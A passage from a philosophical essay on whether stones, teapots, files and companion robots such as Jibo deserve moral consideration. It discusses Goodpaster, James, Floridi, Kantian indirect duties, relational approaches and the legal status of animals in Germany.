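Hoły-Łuczaj and Blok argue that objects that are part natural and part made don't fit this division. Their examples are coral that scientists have genetically modified to thrive in warmer water, and artificial reefs that imitate natural ones to shelter sea life and slow erosion. People designed both, but partly for the good of the ecosystem.

These examples show that an artefact needn't serve only human beings, but neither is a lifeless thing that matters for its own sake. An artificial reef that shelters fish is useful to the fish, so its value is still instrumental. The modified coral is alive, and Goodpaster could say that it has interests no matter where its genes came from.

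Brennan (1984) argues in *The Moral Standing of Natural Objects* that some lifeless things have significant moral status. As James reports the argument, a mountain deserves respect because, unlike a hammer or any other artefact, it isn't essentially a means to anything. But having no purpose doesn't seem to be enough, since a puddle has no purpose either and we don't wrong it by stepping in it.

### For the sake of a teapot

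Simon James, a philosopher at Durham, thinks that both sides have overlooked a possibility. James (2011), in *For the Sake of a Stone?*, accepts that stones, teapots and bicycles have no moral status and that nobody has direct duties to them. Most people infer that a good person, however good, would have no tendency to treat such things well for their own sakes. James rejects the inference:

1. To act for the sake of a thing, we only have to treat it as an end in itself. We don't have to believe that it has moral status.
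2. It is not implausible that a morally good person tends to treat at least some inanimate things gently, for the sake of those things.
3. So a good person may act for the sake of a thing to which nobody owes anything.

Suppose a woman is leaving a teapot she doesn't want in a house that builders will demolish in the morning, and she puts it down carefully instead of dropping it. She may simply want it not to break, for no further purpose and without thinking that the teapot would mind. If acting for the sake of something means acting for its benefit, as it commonly does, Goodpaster's argument would rule out acting for the sake of a teapot. But people also do things for old times' sake without supposing that old times can benefit.

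The second premise is more doubtful. A nurse who is patient with everyone on the ward but slams doors and bangs cups down doesn't seem a worse person than her quieter colleague, or not by much. In James's favor, we tend to think badly of a man who smashes teapots for fun, even if they are his own and nobody is watching. But that may only be because we suspect he would enjoy doing worse things. James needs gentleness with things to be part of being good, not just a sign of it. This is hard to test with examples, because people who are gentle with teapots are probably gentle with children too.

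James's view is nevertheless a hybrid position. He gives things more weight than an instrumentalist does, since how someone treats a teapot can count for or against that person even if it affects nobody else. He also avoids Introna's difficulty about the child and the chair in the burning house. Only the child has a claim to be rescued, so the rescuer doesn't have to compare claims.

### The compressor on Cerro Torre

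In *Why Old Things Matter*, James argues that people who disregard the history of old objects tend to lack humility. His main example comes from mountaineering. In 1959 the Italian climber Cesare Maestri reported that he and Toni Egger had reached the top of Cerro Torre, a granite spire in Patagonia that climbers had thought impossible to climb. An avalanche swept Egger away on the descent, along with the camera that Maestri said contained the proof. Sceptics asked why his account of the route was so vague and why nobody could find his equipment high on the mountain.

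Maestri returned in 1970 with a petrol-powered compressor that weighed more than 300 pounds. He and his team hauled it up the south-east ridge and drove in more than 400 bolts, and he left the compressor hanging from the highest one. He later told an interviewer that he wanted to use climbing as a way of "imposing my personality".

James thinks that a humble person would not have climbed Cerro Torre as Maestri did, because she would have been responding to the mountain's history. Ice, wind and the movement of the earth's crust took millions of years to form its walls, and she would have been reluctant to put her stamp on them for the sake of her own success. She wouldn't have been protecting a living thing. Cerro Torre is a particular mountain with a name, unlike a lump of coal, but that doesn't explain why she would have acted differently from Maestri, who also cared which mountain it was.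 Its age isn't enough either. If an upheaval in 1969 had given the mountain a completely new shape, she might have had few qualms about drilling into rock faces that were a year old.

The argument also applies to artefacts. A humble person who picks up an ancient statue will be struck that it has survived when so many others have not, and will handle it with care. She might see no reason to take special care of it if hundreds of thousands of identical statues had survived, or if it were the last of a batch that a factory made in 1990. James also allows that other considerations can outweigh humility. For instance, a humble person might restore the statue because this would make it much more beautiful.

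James doesn't claim that the bolts harmed Cerro Torre or reduced its value, so Goodpaster could accept everything he says. But humility may not count against the bolts. A climber who compared her efforts with millions of years of geology might decide that 400 bolts were too trivial to matter, since the ice will eventually remove them. The more the mountain's history impresses her, the less she should think she can affect it. James could answer that Maestri was arrogant whatever the bolts did to the rock, because he wanted to humiliate his critics. But James set out to explain the case by something about the mountain, not only by the climber's motives. The statue is a better example, because one careless person can end its history.

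### Floridi's information ethics

In his replies to critics, the philosopher Luciano Floridi accepts the conclusion that Goodpaster rejected. He holds that everything that exists has some moral worth, although in most cases it is very small and other considerations easily override it.

Floridi starts from the idea that we can describe anything at different levels of abstraction. An architect and an accountant describe the same building differently, and which description is better depends on what it is for. Floridi thinks that at one level we can describe every entity as an informational object, which consists of data about its state and rules for how it behaves. In his example of a chess pawn, the data include its colour and square, and the rules determine how it moves and captures. The piece of wood is only a placeholder, so players who lost it could use a bottle top instead.

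Floridi calls the totality of informational objects the infosphere. It includes mountains and people as well as computer files. What is bad for it is entropy, which in his usage means any destruction, corruption or impoverishment of things, and not the quantity that physicists measure. He proposes four principles:

1. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
2. Prevent entropy.
3. Remove entropy.
4. Promote the flourishing of informational objects and of the infosphere as a whole.

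The principles are also ranked, so an action that follows a later one is better. A librarian who doesn't tear the books follows the first principle. She does better if she mends the roof before it leaks, and better still if she repairs a damaged book or adds to the collection.

### Mary and the garbage heap

According to Himma, Floridi's main argument concerns a child called Mary who is born brain-dead. Most people think her body deserves some respect. Floridi argues that theories based on reason, suffering or life can't explain this, because Mary has none of them. His own theory can, because she is still an informational object.

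Himma replies that the other theories can explain why we respect dead bodies. Someone who thinks that reason gives people moral status can say that we respect the bodies of those who were persons, or who would normally have become persons. But Floridi's theory doesn't explain why we should treat Mary's body differently from a rock, since both are equally informational objects. Floridi can add that life and reason increase a thing's worth, but people who reject his theory can say the same.

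Himma also points out that we could give up the intuition about Mary, that we owe respect to a corpse. He shares this intuition, but would sooner give it up than accept the theory's implication that we owe some respect to nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage. This is a strong objection, because people who feel they owe something to a dead body can often explain it by duties to the person's family, whereas very few feel they owe anything to garbage.

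Another of Himma's objections is less convincing. He takes an informational object to be a set of statements describing a thing. Such a set also exists for the son a childless woman might have had, so the imaginary son would have moral status. But Floridi (2009) explains in *Understanding Information Ethics* that informational objects are the entities themselves, understood in terms of information, which excludes a son who never existed.

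### Who has to give a reason?

In *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) argues that the burden of proof lies with people who want to exclude something, so we should treat everything as worthy of respect until someone proves it "guilty" of being worthless. People have often needed persuading that slaves or foreigners counted, and they were wrong to wait for an argument. Floridi adds that it would be odd to demand good reasons before loving something, though we should have them before hating it.

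This may be true of love, but a duty takes time and money that could go to something else, so it is reasonable to ask for an argument. Goodpaster also gives an argument for the other side. Slaves and foreigners could plainly be harmed, whatever their oppressors said, and it is much less clear that stones can be.

Floridi would presumably answer that entropy harms a stone, but then he has to say which changes count as entropy. When a quarry worker splits a block of marble, one object disappears and two take its place. A sculptor then chips away most of one of them, and people call the result an improvement. Floridi reasonably says that such judgments need practical wisdom rather than calculation. But a wise person would probably judge the marble by what people could do with it or see in it, and the theory was supposed to show that the marble has some worth apart from that.

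Floridi also suggests that the duty could arise from what he calls the ontic trust. In law, a trustee looks after property for a beneficiary. In the ontic trust, past and present generations hand over the whole of reality to the agents now living, who must look after it for the benefit of everything that exists or will exist. The comparison is attractive for future people, but it doesn't show that we owe anything to stones. A trust of this kind is for someone's benefit, so we would first have to know that a stone can benefit.

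*Ethics for things* (Adam, 2008) defends Floridi by drawing on actor-network theory, the idea that things mediate moral action, and other sources. But helping to shape what people do, as Verbeek's speed bump does, doesn't give a thing any claim on them.

### Brey's alternative

Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, is more sympathetic. He agrees with Floridi that moral concern should extend beyond human beings, and that at least some inanimate things deserve respect. But he denies that they need intrinsic value to deserve it. We teach children to respect other people's belongings because the owners need or love them. A flag is a piece of cloth that deserves respect because of what it symbolises, and it could lose that meaning. Even if rocks and works of art had intrinsic value, they might have it for different reasons, and it wouldn't follow that everything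 else has it too.

Brey also objects that the theory gives everything equal worth. If things have worth simply as informational objects, a human being is worth no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi replies that having some worth doesn't mean having the same worth, just as all physical objects take up space without all being the same size. This answers the objection but doesn't explain what makes some things worth more. In his 2009 replies, Floridi says an entity ranks higher the more it contributes to the welfare of the infosphere, so we may destroy a virus for the good of the rest.

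This ranking implies that a patient in a coma has a lower moral standing than the surgeon who operates on her, because the patient contributes less to the whole. Few of us would accept that. Contribution to the whole is also a kind of instrumental value, so the minimal worth that everything has for its own sake has very little effect on any difficult decision.

The two also disagree about whether information exists in things independently of observers. We can learn from a tree's rings that it is fifty years old, but Brey argues that we can do so only because we have concepts such as tree and year, which a Martian might lack. If being an informational object depends on an observer, it can't give anything intrinsic value. Floridi answers that water doesn't become H2O because a chemist chooses to describe it that way. The comparison works only if things have an informational structure as water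 has a chemical one, and Brey objects that Floridi hasn't yet shown that they do.

Brey suggests that Floridi should still hold that things deserve respect but stop claiming that they have intrinsic value. Things would then deserve respect because of what they mean or could mean to people or animals. Floridi thinks this would set ethics back by decades because it puts human beings at the centre again. Brey's theory is more modest than Floridi's. Brey still calls the things that deserve respect moral patients, but when we respect a neighbour's hammer for the neighbour's sake, our duty is indirect. The hammer then has moral relevance without moral status, which many instrumentalists could accept.

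### Two files

Suppose a man is hired to empty a dead stranger's flat. He finds two files on the computer, a song that the stranger recorded in 1990 and never played to anyone, and a printer manual that has a thousand other copies. The stranger had no family and left no instructions. Nobody will ever look for either file, and the disk has plenty of space, but the man deletes both.

By Goodpaster's argument, the man harmed neither file, because files have no interests. If deleting the song was worse, the reason must involve people. The story has no listeners to disappoint, so the only person left to consider is the dead stranger, who may have hoped that someone would hear the song. If we owe the dead nothing, the man did nothing wrong.

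James could agree that the man owed the song nothing and still think a better person would have hesitated. Such a person might have kept the song for its own sake. Sparing the manual for its own sake is harder to imagine, since a thousand others are exactly like it. The argument from humility adds little, because the song is no older than James's imaginary batch of statues. If the man had thrown away the only surviving wax cylinder of a singer from the 1890s, humility would have been a reason to stop.

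For Floridi, deleting the song causes entropy, so the man needed some reason to do it, though a weak one might be enough. The manual is a harder case because the answer depends on whether the informational object is the text or the particular copy. If it is the text, a thousand copies preserve it and nothing of worth is lost. If it is the copy, the man has destroyed one object in each case, and Floridi needs another way to explain why losing the song is worse. His remark that the information revolution makes objects "perfectly clonable" fits the first answer better. But the same reasoning implies that someone who smashes one of a thousand identical mugs also destroys nothing of worth.

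*The moral status of information and information technologies* proposes irreplaceability as one possible ground for the moral status of information. The song would then count and the copy of the manual would not, which is probably what most people would say. But irreplaceability can't be enough by itself, because a file of a million random digits is as irreplaceable as the song, and nobody would regret losing it. The song seems worth keeping because it is the sort of thing a person could enjoy or be moved by, even if nobody ever will be. This helps James, who can say that the man had a reason to care about the song although he couldn't harm it. It helps Floridi less, because the random digits are an informational object too.

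### Three verdicts on Jibo

The three views differ less about Jibo than one might expect. For Goodpaster, switching off the servers could harm the owners but not the robots, because Jibo, like the vacuum cleaner, was not alive.

James would agree that nobody owed Jibo anything, so he would have to reject the WIRED reviewer's feeling of owing the robot a hospice. But he could approve of the kindness behind that feeling. An owner who dusts a silent Jibo and gives it a place on the shelf may be acting for its sake, without believing that it feels anything or has a right to be there. Humility gives her no special reason to do so, since the robots were new and there were thousands of them.

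Floridi would say that SQN needed a reason to switch off the servers, but the cost of running them would probably be reason enough. He should object more strongly to erasing the last copy of Jibo's software than to scrapping one robot. Unlike Introna, he would consider NTT Disruption's "digital twin" a good way to preserve most of what was there.

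## Duties about robots that do not rest on what robots feel

Robots are a harder case than stones or teapots because some of them behave as if they had feelings, and people respond to this behaviour even when they know how it works. Two arguments try to derive duties from these responses without settling whether robots feel. One comes from Immanuel Kant and concerns what cruelty does to the person who is cruel. The other is Mark Coeckelbergh's relational approach, which holds that a robot can acquire moral status from its place in people's lives.

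### Kant's old dog

Kant thought that only beings who can govern themselves by reason have moral status. He accepted that animals feel, but he didn't think they could reason in this way, so he concluded that people owe them nothing directly. A man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. But he damages his own humanity, and Kant warned that anyone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

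1. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

The duty is indirect because the man owes it to the people he might later treat harshly, so it applies even though he owns the dog.

Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, extended this reasoning to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012), which considered whether robotic companions should have limited legal protection, modeled on laws against animal abuse. If cruelty to animals makes people inhumane, she argued, then cruelty to companion robots may do the same. Flattery's version replaces the animals with "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave as though they could feel pleasure and pain. This excludes washing machines and factory robots,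 since hardly anyone reacts to them as though they could feel pain.

Property law forbids people from smashing a neighbour's robot dog. A law based on this argument would also forbid them from smashing their own.

Coeckelbergh and others object that such a robot would have rights in name only, because the purpose of protecting it is to protect people. Flattery answers that anyone who uses the argument already assumes that robots have no moral status, so the robot isn't denied anything it is owed. He is right, but if robots have no moral status, "rights" is a misleading word. A ban on striking matches in a dry forest doesn't give matches a right not to be struck. The argument gives robots moral relevance, and an instrumentalist could accept all of it.

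### Watching a robot get hurt

The argument needs people to have moral reactions to robots, because they can't wear out a reaction they never had. There is good evidence that they do. In 2013 Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed about forty people one video of a person treating Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, kindly and another of a person torturing it. The participants were more physiologically aroused during the torture video, and afterwards they reported more negative feelings and some pity for the robot. Some had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, but this made no difference.

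In 2015, Suzuki and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of fifteen adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands, some in painful situations, such as a knife cutting a finger. A later part of the brain's response differed between painful and harmless pictures for both kinds of hand. An earlier part differed only for human hands, although the difference between human and robot hands fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers concluded that people empathise with robots much as they do with humans, but that the response is weaker at the start. Fifteen people is a small sample, and a picture of a knife cutting a finger may attract attention without arousing much sympathy.

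Flattery collects several other studies. In 2009 Riek and colleagues found that people felt more empathy for a mistreated robot in a video if it looked human. Seo and colleagues reported in 2015 that people empathised more with a physically present robot that acted as if it feared losing its memory. Darling and colleagues found that people showed more empathy towards a Hexbug Nano, a robot insect, if they had heard a description of its emotional life.

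Darling also ran workshops in which groups played with Pleo robot dinosaurs for about forty-five minutes. They were uncomfortable when she told them to punish the robots, and they all refused when she told them to destroy them. Her interest began with her own Pleo. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, Built In's extract from her book, she recalls feeling agonised as it dangled in the air, although she knew exactly what its makers had programmed it to do.

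These studies are evidence about people, not about whether a robot feels anything, because the people would have reacted the same way if it felt nothing. The participants in Suzuki's experiment saw only pictures of a robot.

The philosopher Paula Sweeney doubts that Kant's argument carries over to robots. When a dog yelps, we believe it is in pain. We don't believe this about a robot, so someone who gets used to hitting robots isn't getting used to hitting things they think can suffer. Flattery replies that our reactions depend more on what we see than on what we believe. A 2015 video of an employee kicking Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, upset many viewers even though they didn't think Spot could suffer.

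The experiments show that people can have the reaction without the belief. But Flattery also depends on the belief making little difference to what happens when people override the reaction, and the experiments didn't test this. Medical students have to overcome a strong aversion to cutting into a body. Surgeons don't seem more violent than other people, presumably because they know the cut is for the patient's good. Someone who knows that a robot feels nothing may similarly be able to separate how they treat it from how they treat beings that do feel.

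### Does cruelty to robots spread?

Flattery knows of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and Darling has said the same. Flattery looks for indirect evidence in research on video games and on cruelty to animals.

In 2020 the American Psychological Association linked violent video games to more aggression and less empathy, but other researchers have found no such link, and nobody has established that the games cause real-world violence. Flattery points out that this would be hard to establish even if it were true, because no ethics board would approve an experiment that gave people violent games for a long time and then an opportunity to assault somebody. He also thinks that a robot may affect people more than a character on a screen does, because it is physically there.

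Flattery considers the research on animals more relevant. People who are violent to animals are more likely to be violent to humans, but Sweeney objects that this doesn't show which causes which, and that a lack of empathy could cause both. Flattery accepts that a lack of empathy probably explains some cases, but thinks abusing animals could also make it worse.

Darling's own research raises the same difficulty for robots. She told the MIT Alumni Association that in a study at the Media Lab, people with little empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with a lot of it, and that researchers could therefore use a robot to measure empathy. If so, hitting the robot may only be a sign of what someone is already like, in which case a law against it would not make people kinder.

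A 2025 experiment tested whether dealings with a machine carry over to dealings with people, though it did not involve cruelty. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships, but people who thought of it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. This fits Flattery's view that lifelike machines matter most, but self-reports are weak evidence of such effects, and three weeks may be too short to change a habit.

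The first premise is therefore a reasonable guess with little direct support. That is enough reason for a parent to stop a toddler from hitting a robot dog, since stopping the child does no harm and toddlers are still learning how to treat others, but it is a poor basis for prosecuting an adult who does the same thing alone.

Some defenders of the argument would accept less evidence. Susan Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, thinks we must require respect for robots if there is "any chance" that our behaviour towards humans would otherwise suffer. But a third glass of wine or a stressful job might also make us treat people worse, and as Flattery says, banning everything of that kind would go too far.

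### Making robots less lifelike

Flattery's own objection is that if lifelike robots are dangerous because they tempt people into habits of cruelty, a society could protect people more easily by making fewer of them than by passing laws to protect the robots. He proposes that, other things being equal, designers should minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will deal with.

Flattery's standard is stricter than asking designers to be honest. Margaret Boden and colleagues recommended making a robot's machine nature transparent so that it can't exploit vulnerable users. A robot puppy with a clear panel over its circuits might meet their standard, but it would not meet Flattery's, because people who can see the circuits may still flinch when the puppy whimpers. Bryson also opposes making robots into companions, but partly because she thinks people should save their care for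 one another.

Flattery allows exceptions, for instance where a robot needs a lifelike appearance to provide health care. One plausible example is Huggable, a robot teddy bear that keeps children company during long hospital stays and would presumably do this less well if it looked less lifelike.

According to Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, Robert Sparrow thinks that what people do to robots can represent something morally important. Kicking a robot dog can reflect badly on someone because of what the kick represents, even if it never leads to anything worse. But Sparrow doesn't think that treating a robot well can reflect well on anyone.

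This asymmetry is a problem for James, who thinks that gentleness with a teapot can be part of a good character. The asymmetry has some support, since a man who burns an effigy of his neighbour shows hatred, but he wouldn't show the neighbour any kindness by keeping the effigy dry. But a child who tucks a doll into bed seems to show real gentleness, and it would be odd not to count that in her favour if we would count throwing the doll downstairs against her.

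### Coeckelbergh's argument

Coeckelbergh thinks that arguments like Kant's leave out something important. In 2010 he argued roughly as follows:

1. The usual arguments give an entity moral consideration because of some property, such as reason or the capacity to suffer.
2. People disagree about which property matters, and it is hard to prove that another being has it.
3. Indirect arguments don't avoid this problem, because they rely on the properties of humans. They also make our concern for a robot depend entirely on our own good.
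4. So we should base moral consideration on how an entity appears to us within a particular relationship and a particular society.

He places moral status in the relation between the person and the robot, which the society around them helps to shape, and not only in the mind of the person who gives it. So there is no general answer to what people owe robots. A robot that shares in family life might deserve some consideration, though less than a human being, while an identical one in a warehouse might deserve none.

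Coeckelbergh applies the same method to animals. He wants us to start by comparing how people live with pigs in the meat industry with how they live with pets, not by asking what kind of animal a pig is. The comparison is a good way to make someone uneasy about eating pork. But it works because pigs are so much like dogs, and the important similarities are in the animals themselves. If only relationships mattered, a farmer could reply that pigs and pets stand in different relationships to people and so deserve different treatment.

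Relationships with robots can be more than a private whim. After Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older models of its robot dog Aibo, some owners in Japan held funerals for their dogs. A funeral is a shared practice, which is closer to what Coeckelbergh has in mind than one person's fondness for a gadget. However, a company has a lot of control over how its robot appears to people. If moral status depended on appearances, Sony could have raised the dogs' moral status by changing their design.

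### Müller's pencils

Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, tries to show that the relational approach has absurd consequences. He takes it to rely on the principle that a thing has moral status if someone feels responsible for it. Müller likes good pencils and expects people to treat them with care, so by this principle his pencils would have moral status.

Coeckelbergh could fairly object that he never made moral status depend on one person's feelings, so Müller imagines a whole society that worships pencils. Its members could ask visitors to respect their customs, but the visitors wouldn't have to conclude that pencils are moral patients. Müller adds that a society that thought red-haired women had no moral status would be wrong.

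The second example is more damaging because people have excluded one another in just this way. Coeckelbergh says that we can and must criticise the differences between societies, but he needs to explain what we could appeal to when we do. The obvious criticism appeals to the women's properties, since red-haired women can suffer and reason as well as anyone else, whatever their neighbours think.

Coeckelbergh could avoid the problem by letting relationships add moral status but never remove it. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren held a mixed view of this kind, in which both properties and relationships count. Red-haired women would then keep their moral status whatever others believed about them, and a household robot might still gain some from its place in the family. Müller finds it hard to see how beliefs could give a robot moral status but not remove it. The view is coherent, though, because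 a parent who adopts a child takes on new duties to the child, and nobody thinks parents could cancel a child's basic rights by neglecting it. But Coeckelbergh rejects Warren's view because he thinks the two kinds of criteria belong to conflicting pictures of society.

The adoption example also shows the limits of the mixed view. The child was a moral patient before the adoption, which only changed who owed the child what. Extending the idea to robots would require showing that a relationship can make a moral patient of something that wasn't one.

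### If nobody can check

Defenders of the relational approach often reply that we have no alternative, because we can't observe whether another being feels. Müller agrees that there is no proper scientific test for consciousness, but denies that this leaves us free to decide as we like. To find out whether fish feel pain, biologists look for the theory that best explains how fish behave and how their nervous systems work. They may never be certain, but they rely on this evidence rather than on how they feel about fish. Similarly, a jury can't see whether a defendant meant to kill, but that doesn't make his intention depend on how the jurors relate to him.

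John Danaher, a legal philosopher, draws a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. He proposes that we should give a robot moral status if it consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that has it. Müller objects that good evidence can still mislead, and that a designer can build a robot to make people believe it has moral status. This is a good reason to be careful with the evidence, but it doesn't refute Danaher's rule, which is about what we should do when behaviour is the best evidence available. The rule wouldn't have given Jibo moral status, because Jibo behaved very little like a person or even a dog.

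### Derived moral status

Müller still thinks it would be wrong to step on his pencil. The pencil, like a teddy bear, a religious symbol or the flag of someone's favourite football club, deserves what he calls consideration, because harming it affects a person who has moral status. He suggests that we could call this a "derived moral status" and compares it to the value of coins, which depends entirely on what people do with them.

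In the terms used so far, derived moral status is moral relevance together with an indirect duty, so the word "status" adds only a risk of confusion. The owner can waive the duty by saying he never liked the pencil, just as the neighbour could with the plants. The idea resembles Brey's view that things deserve respect because of what they mean to people, and Müller cites Brey in support.

This is also how Müller's view differs from Darling's. If a woman takes a hammer to her own robot dog and nobody else cares about it, she violates no duty that derives from an owner's attachment. Darling's argument still gives her a reason to stop, because of what she might become. Müller accepts that we judge people by how they treat objects, and that this might influence how they treat people, but he doesn't think either point makes the dog a moral patient.

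### Puzio's house

In *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), Anna Puzio, a philosopher at the University of Twente, criticises Coeckelbergh's approach for still treating people and robots as separate individuals who then enter into relationships. She argues that it also still depends on properties, though now on those a robot appears to have. She worries that a robot may appear different to different people, whereas a concept such as dignity is supposed to protect people however they appear.

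Puzio's alternative is an "eco-relational" approach, named from the Greek word for a house, which she imagines people, animals and robots sharing. She argues that intelligence and emotion are things that beings do, in a particular body and with the help of other things. A bird finds its way back to its nest without anything like a paper map, and a dolphin's inability to use a computer doesn't make it stupid. Much of what we call human intelligence now relies on computers too. Puzio describes robot-assisted surgery as a "co-action" that neither the surgeon nor the robot could have performed alone.

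She is right that a test designed around human beings will tend to favour them. But, as with Verbeek's ultrasound scanner, it doesn't follow that the surgeon owes the robot anything. She needs her gut bacteria even more, yet she would not wrong them by taking an antibiotic.

Puzio concedes several serious problems with her approach. She says that how we treat an entity can't depend only on our subjective relationship with it. She also asks how anybody could be responsible for anything if people and things are as entangled as she thinks, and she doubts that courts could easily apply her approach. If something besides relationships has to count, she needs to say what it is, and the entity's properties are the obvious candidate.

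### Four tiers of attachment

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, try to turn the relational approach into rules for companies. They published their framework, Relate, in March 2026. Its main principle is that moral consideration arises from relationships and does not have to wait for proof of consciousness. They add that consideration should come in degrees, that it should reflect how well a system can sustain a relationship, and that it must take account of the energy and materials the system uses. They then sort systems into four tiers:

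| Tier | Examples | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: tool use | Calculators, search engines | Follow ordinary safety and consumer law |
| 1: instrumental relation | Recommendation algorithms, coding assistants | Tell users that the system adapts to them |
| 2: affective relation | Google's chatbot LaMDA | Answer for the emotional effects of the design and watch for dependence |
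| 3: deep relational bond | Replika, Character.ai | Also prepare users before changing a companion's personality, and protect vulnerable users |

The public seems to judge machines partly by whether they have a body and how they behave. In an experiment with 1,163 people, cited by Pasandi and Pasandi, Ladak and colleagues found that participants gave more moral consideration to an AI system if it had a body, helped others, made its own decisions or expressed emotion.

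Their main case is Replika, a companion app with more than 25 million users by 2023. That February, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, the company removed the chatbot's romantic and sexual features without warning. Users wrote that it had "lobotomized" their companions. Researchers at Harvard Business School studied posts in a Replika forum on Reddit and found that the share about mental health rose fivefold after the change, from 0.13% to 0.65%. Because the change was sudden, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey of lonely people would be. Under Relate, the company would have had to tell users that it had designed the app to create attachment, and to support them before it altered their companions.

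These requirements are sensible, but they protect the users, and an instrumentalist could support every one of them. The philosophers Nick Munn and Dan Weijers, whom Nyholm discusses, reach a similar conclusion more directly. They suggest that when people become attached to an app, the company may acquire new responsibilities, such as not deleting it.

Only the highest tier includes anything for the machine's own sake, and here Pasandi and Pasandi change their argument. They say that wrongly denying moral standing to a system that might be conscious would be worse than wrongly granting it. That may be true, but it brings back the question about consciousness that they wanted to set aside. It also fits badly with their tiers, which depend largely on how attached people become, because a system nobody likes could be far more likely to be conscious than a popular one. In the 1960s, people grew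 attached to ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than match keywords.

Some AI developers already take precautions for the sake of their models because they are uncertain whether the models are moral patients. In 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the models it had released. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median estimate of the chance that any AI system then had subjective experience was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public. Supporters of precaution argue that a realistic possibility is enough to justify taking an AI system's welfare into account, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called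 research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Proof that Claude felt nothing would remove this reason for letting it leave a conversation, but not Darling's reason for not abusing it, which does not depend on what the machine feels.

### Switching off Jibo

Kant's argument gives little reason to object to SQN shutting down Jibo's servers, because an employee who shuts down a server sees some lights go out and has no sympathy to suppress. The argument applies more to what happened in people's homes. A father who smashed the family's silent Jibo in front of his daughter and told her not to be so silly would be teaching her to ignore the sympathy she will need with other people. Sammy Stuard did better by taking his granddaughter's distress seriously.

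Flattery would also question the design, because his principle required the company to have a good reason for making Jibo seem alive. Without its lifelike features, Jibo would have been little more than an expensive speaker, so the principle might have ruled out the product.

The relational approach makes a better case for obligations on the part of Jibo's owners than on the part of SQN. If relationships create obligations, Kenneth Williams may have had some to the Jibo on his desk, but SQN had no such relationship with it. Coeckelbergh could say that the wider society's relationship with companion robots matters too, but most Americans never bought a Jibo, so American society had little relationship with it.

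It is much easier to explain what SQN owed to Williams. He cared about the robot, and the company could hurt him by switching it off. This is Müller's derived status, and it supports the measures Pasandi and Pasandi recommend for companions: fair warning, and help for owners before the personality disappears. Since a company that is about to close can rarely afford to help anybody, the duty would have to begin earlier. Jibo's makers could have set aside part of their funding to pay for keeping the servers running or shutting them down in an orderly way.

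If a robot's moral status derives from people's attachment to it, that status lasts only as long as somebody cares about it. A guest who knocked Christal White's Jibo down the stairs after she grew fond of it would have owed her an apology. If she had already thrown it out, he would have owed nobody anything, unless he had kicked it and Darling is right that abusing robots can make people treat others worse.

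## Legal statuses between person and thing

Unlike affection for a robot, which can fade, a legal status lasts until a court or legislature changes it. Legal systems have long given certain things a status of their own. If these arrangements work, a stable position between tool and rights-bearer may be possible.

### Persons, things and what a right contains

In the second century, the Roman jurist Gaius divided private law into the law of persons, things and actions. *Neither persons nor things* (Bernet Kempers, 2021) describes the division between person and thing as the traditional basis of European private law. Roughly, persons hold rights, and things are what they hold rights over. A company counts as a person because it can own a van, sign a lease and owe money, even though it has no feelings.

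The division between persons and things was never clear-cut, and Gunkel thinks it no longer works. Gaius classed slaves both as persons and as things an owner could sell. A slave could do much of what a legal person does, but for the master's benefit. For example, a slave could run a business with a fund called a peculium, which legally belonged to the master. People who traded with the slave could usually recover no more from the master than the fund was worth.

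In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld explained how such mixtures are possible by pointing out that lawyers use the word "right" for four different things. The owner of a bicycle has a claim that other people leave it alone, which means they have a duty to do so. She has a privilege of riding it, because she has no duty not to. She has a power to sell it, and selling it changes who owes what to whom. And she has an immunity, because nobody else can sell it without her agreement.

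A person can hold some of Hohfeld's four kinds of legal right (claims, privileges, powers and immunities) without the others. A friend who borrows a bicycle has the privilege of riding it but not the power to sell it. A baby who inherits a house has a claim against trespassers, but a guardian has to exercise the powers. A legislature can therefore give an entity one or two of the four and withhold the rest. However, Hohfeld thought that legal relations ultimately hold between human beings, and that talk of a company's rights is shorthand for the rights of the people involved.

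### A dog in Germany

Since 1990, section 90a of the German Civil Code has provided that animals are not things. Special statutes protect them, but the provisions on things still apply to them, "with the necessary modifications", unless the law provides otherwise (English text in Global Animal Law's *Animal Welfare Act*). So people can still buy a dog, own it and reclaim it from a thief.

Course materials from the Max Planck Institute in Hamburg list several of the necessary modifications, including a rule that compensation for an injured animal may exceed its market price. A driver who injures a mongrel with no market value may therefore have to pay a large vet's bill. Creditors can't normally seize a family pet, and owners have to follow animal protection law in what they do with their animals.

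Under German law, a dog has no rights of its own. It can't inherit, so an owner who wants to provide for it must leave money to a person on condition that they look after it. No one can sue in its name either. In 2019 the campaign group PETA brought a constitutional complaint on behalf of piglets against castration without anaesthetic, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear it. The animal welfare statute forbids causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without good reason, and public officials enforce it.

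Some of these rules serve the owner, who receives the compensation. But the owner can't waive the rule against causing pain, so by the test of who could waive a duty, it protects the dog for its own sake.

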